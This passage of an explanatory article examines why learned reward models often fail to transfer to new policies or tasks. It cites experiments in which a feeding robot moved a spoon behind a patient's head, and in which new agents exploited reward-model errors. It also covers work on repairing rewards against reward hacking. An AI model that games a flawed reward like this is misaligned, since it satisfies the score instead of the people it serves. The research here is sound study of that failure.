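The two scores agree whenever the spoon is in front of the face, as it also was in the test clips. When the robot was trained to maximise the learned score, it moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Reinforcement learning had worked correctly, because the learned reward scored this behaviour above successful feeding, by 277 to 124.

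Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion: the reward model relies on a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed greatly improved the robot's performance. They also recommend collecting new comparisons as training goes on, because someone who saw a spoon behind a patient's head would immediately reject that behaviour.

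Learned rewards can fail to carry over to new tasks even when they aren't learned from comparisons. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes networks fitted directly to the true rewards in simple grid worlds. One matched the true reward closely in the world where it was trained but gave quite different values when the researchers changed the world. In one changed world, a learned reward would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the goal.

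### Training a second policy

If a reward model had captured the task, a developer could use it to replace the robot's policy with one trained from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing a learned reward and using it to train a new policy with random starting weights. This is a very mild form of transfer, since the task, the environment and the robot stay the same.

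Training a second policy from scratch with the learned reward model often failed. In one experiment, a simulated running robot practised for between 1 million and 8 million steps, while a program labelled the same number of comparisons each time. More practice made the original policy better and the second policy worse. McKinney and colleagues think this happened because a well-practised robot produces mostly good clips. The reward model is then trained on few clumsy movements, so its scores do little to help a beginner.

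They found another cause in a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agent rarely went outside, so few comparisons covered the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gave a square there a very high score by accident. The original agent never found that square, but a new agent could. Averaging five reward models removed the problem because they seldom made the same mistake.

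Ibarz and colleagues had earlier found similar failures in Atari games. McKinney and colleagues conclude that when a reward model can train only the policy it was trained alongside, the method is really learning a policy, and the reward is a temporary aid.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a flawed hand-written reward function and uses preferences to correct it. New policies trained on the repaired rewards performed near-optimally in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. This may have worked because a hand-written reward already gives sensible scores to behavior that the preference comparisons don't cover, such as the clumsy movements of a policy early in training. However, the glucose policy got worse with much longer training.

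### Label format or pre-training?

The format of the labels doesn't explain why some preferences carried over to new tasks and others didn't. Both good-or-bad ratings and comparisons carried over between languages, and labels of correct and incorrect steps carried over from easy to hard maths. But a robot trained on tens of thousands of error-free comparisons moved a spoon behind a patient's head. The source of the labels made a large difference even when the format was the same, as votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange show.

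Pre-training explains much more of the transfer. The successful language experiments all started from networks pre-trained on enormous amounts of text, often in many languages. The maths-only result is the best evidence, because the transfer was broad even though the labels were narrow. In the robotics work, Hejna and Sadigh's reward model was trained on ten tasks before it was applied to a new one. The reward models that failed in McKinney's experiments had been trained on only one.

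But the language experiments were also easier in that many of them used a reward model only to choose among responses an ordinary language model had already written, which were fairly normal text. The robots trained against the learned reward for many thousands of steps, which gave them time to find behaviour that no label covered. A reward model can pass a test of the kind used for WorldPM and still fail when something is trained against it for that long, as Tien's accuracy figures show.

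None of these experiments isolates the effect of using comparisons instead of ratings. To do that, researchers could have the same people rate and compare the same responses, fit a reward model to each kind of feedback from the same starting network, and use each model to train a policy on an unfamiliar kind of task. Until someone runs that test, it remains possible that comparisons transfer slightly better or worse than ratings.

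Comparisons do make it easier in practice to collect data from many questions or tasks. A popular question on a forum attracts more votes for all its answers, so raw vote counts from different questions aren't on the same scale. Comparing two answers to the same question removes much of that problem. Hejna and Sadigh point out that a developer can also create comparisons for an old robot task by ranking the behaviour of the policy trained for that task above the behaviour of policies trained for other tasks. Pooling ratings from ten tasks, by contrast, would require a 7 for opening a drawer to mean the same as a 7 for closing a window.

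Many developers in 2026 rely on pre-training even more directly, by giving a language model a rubric for the new task and asking it to judge the results. Pre-training already enables the model to recognize that a torn shirt is bad, but the owner still has to specify how she likes her socks.
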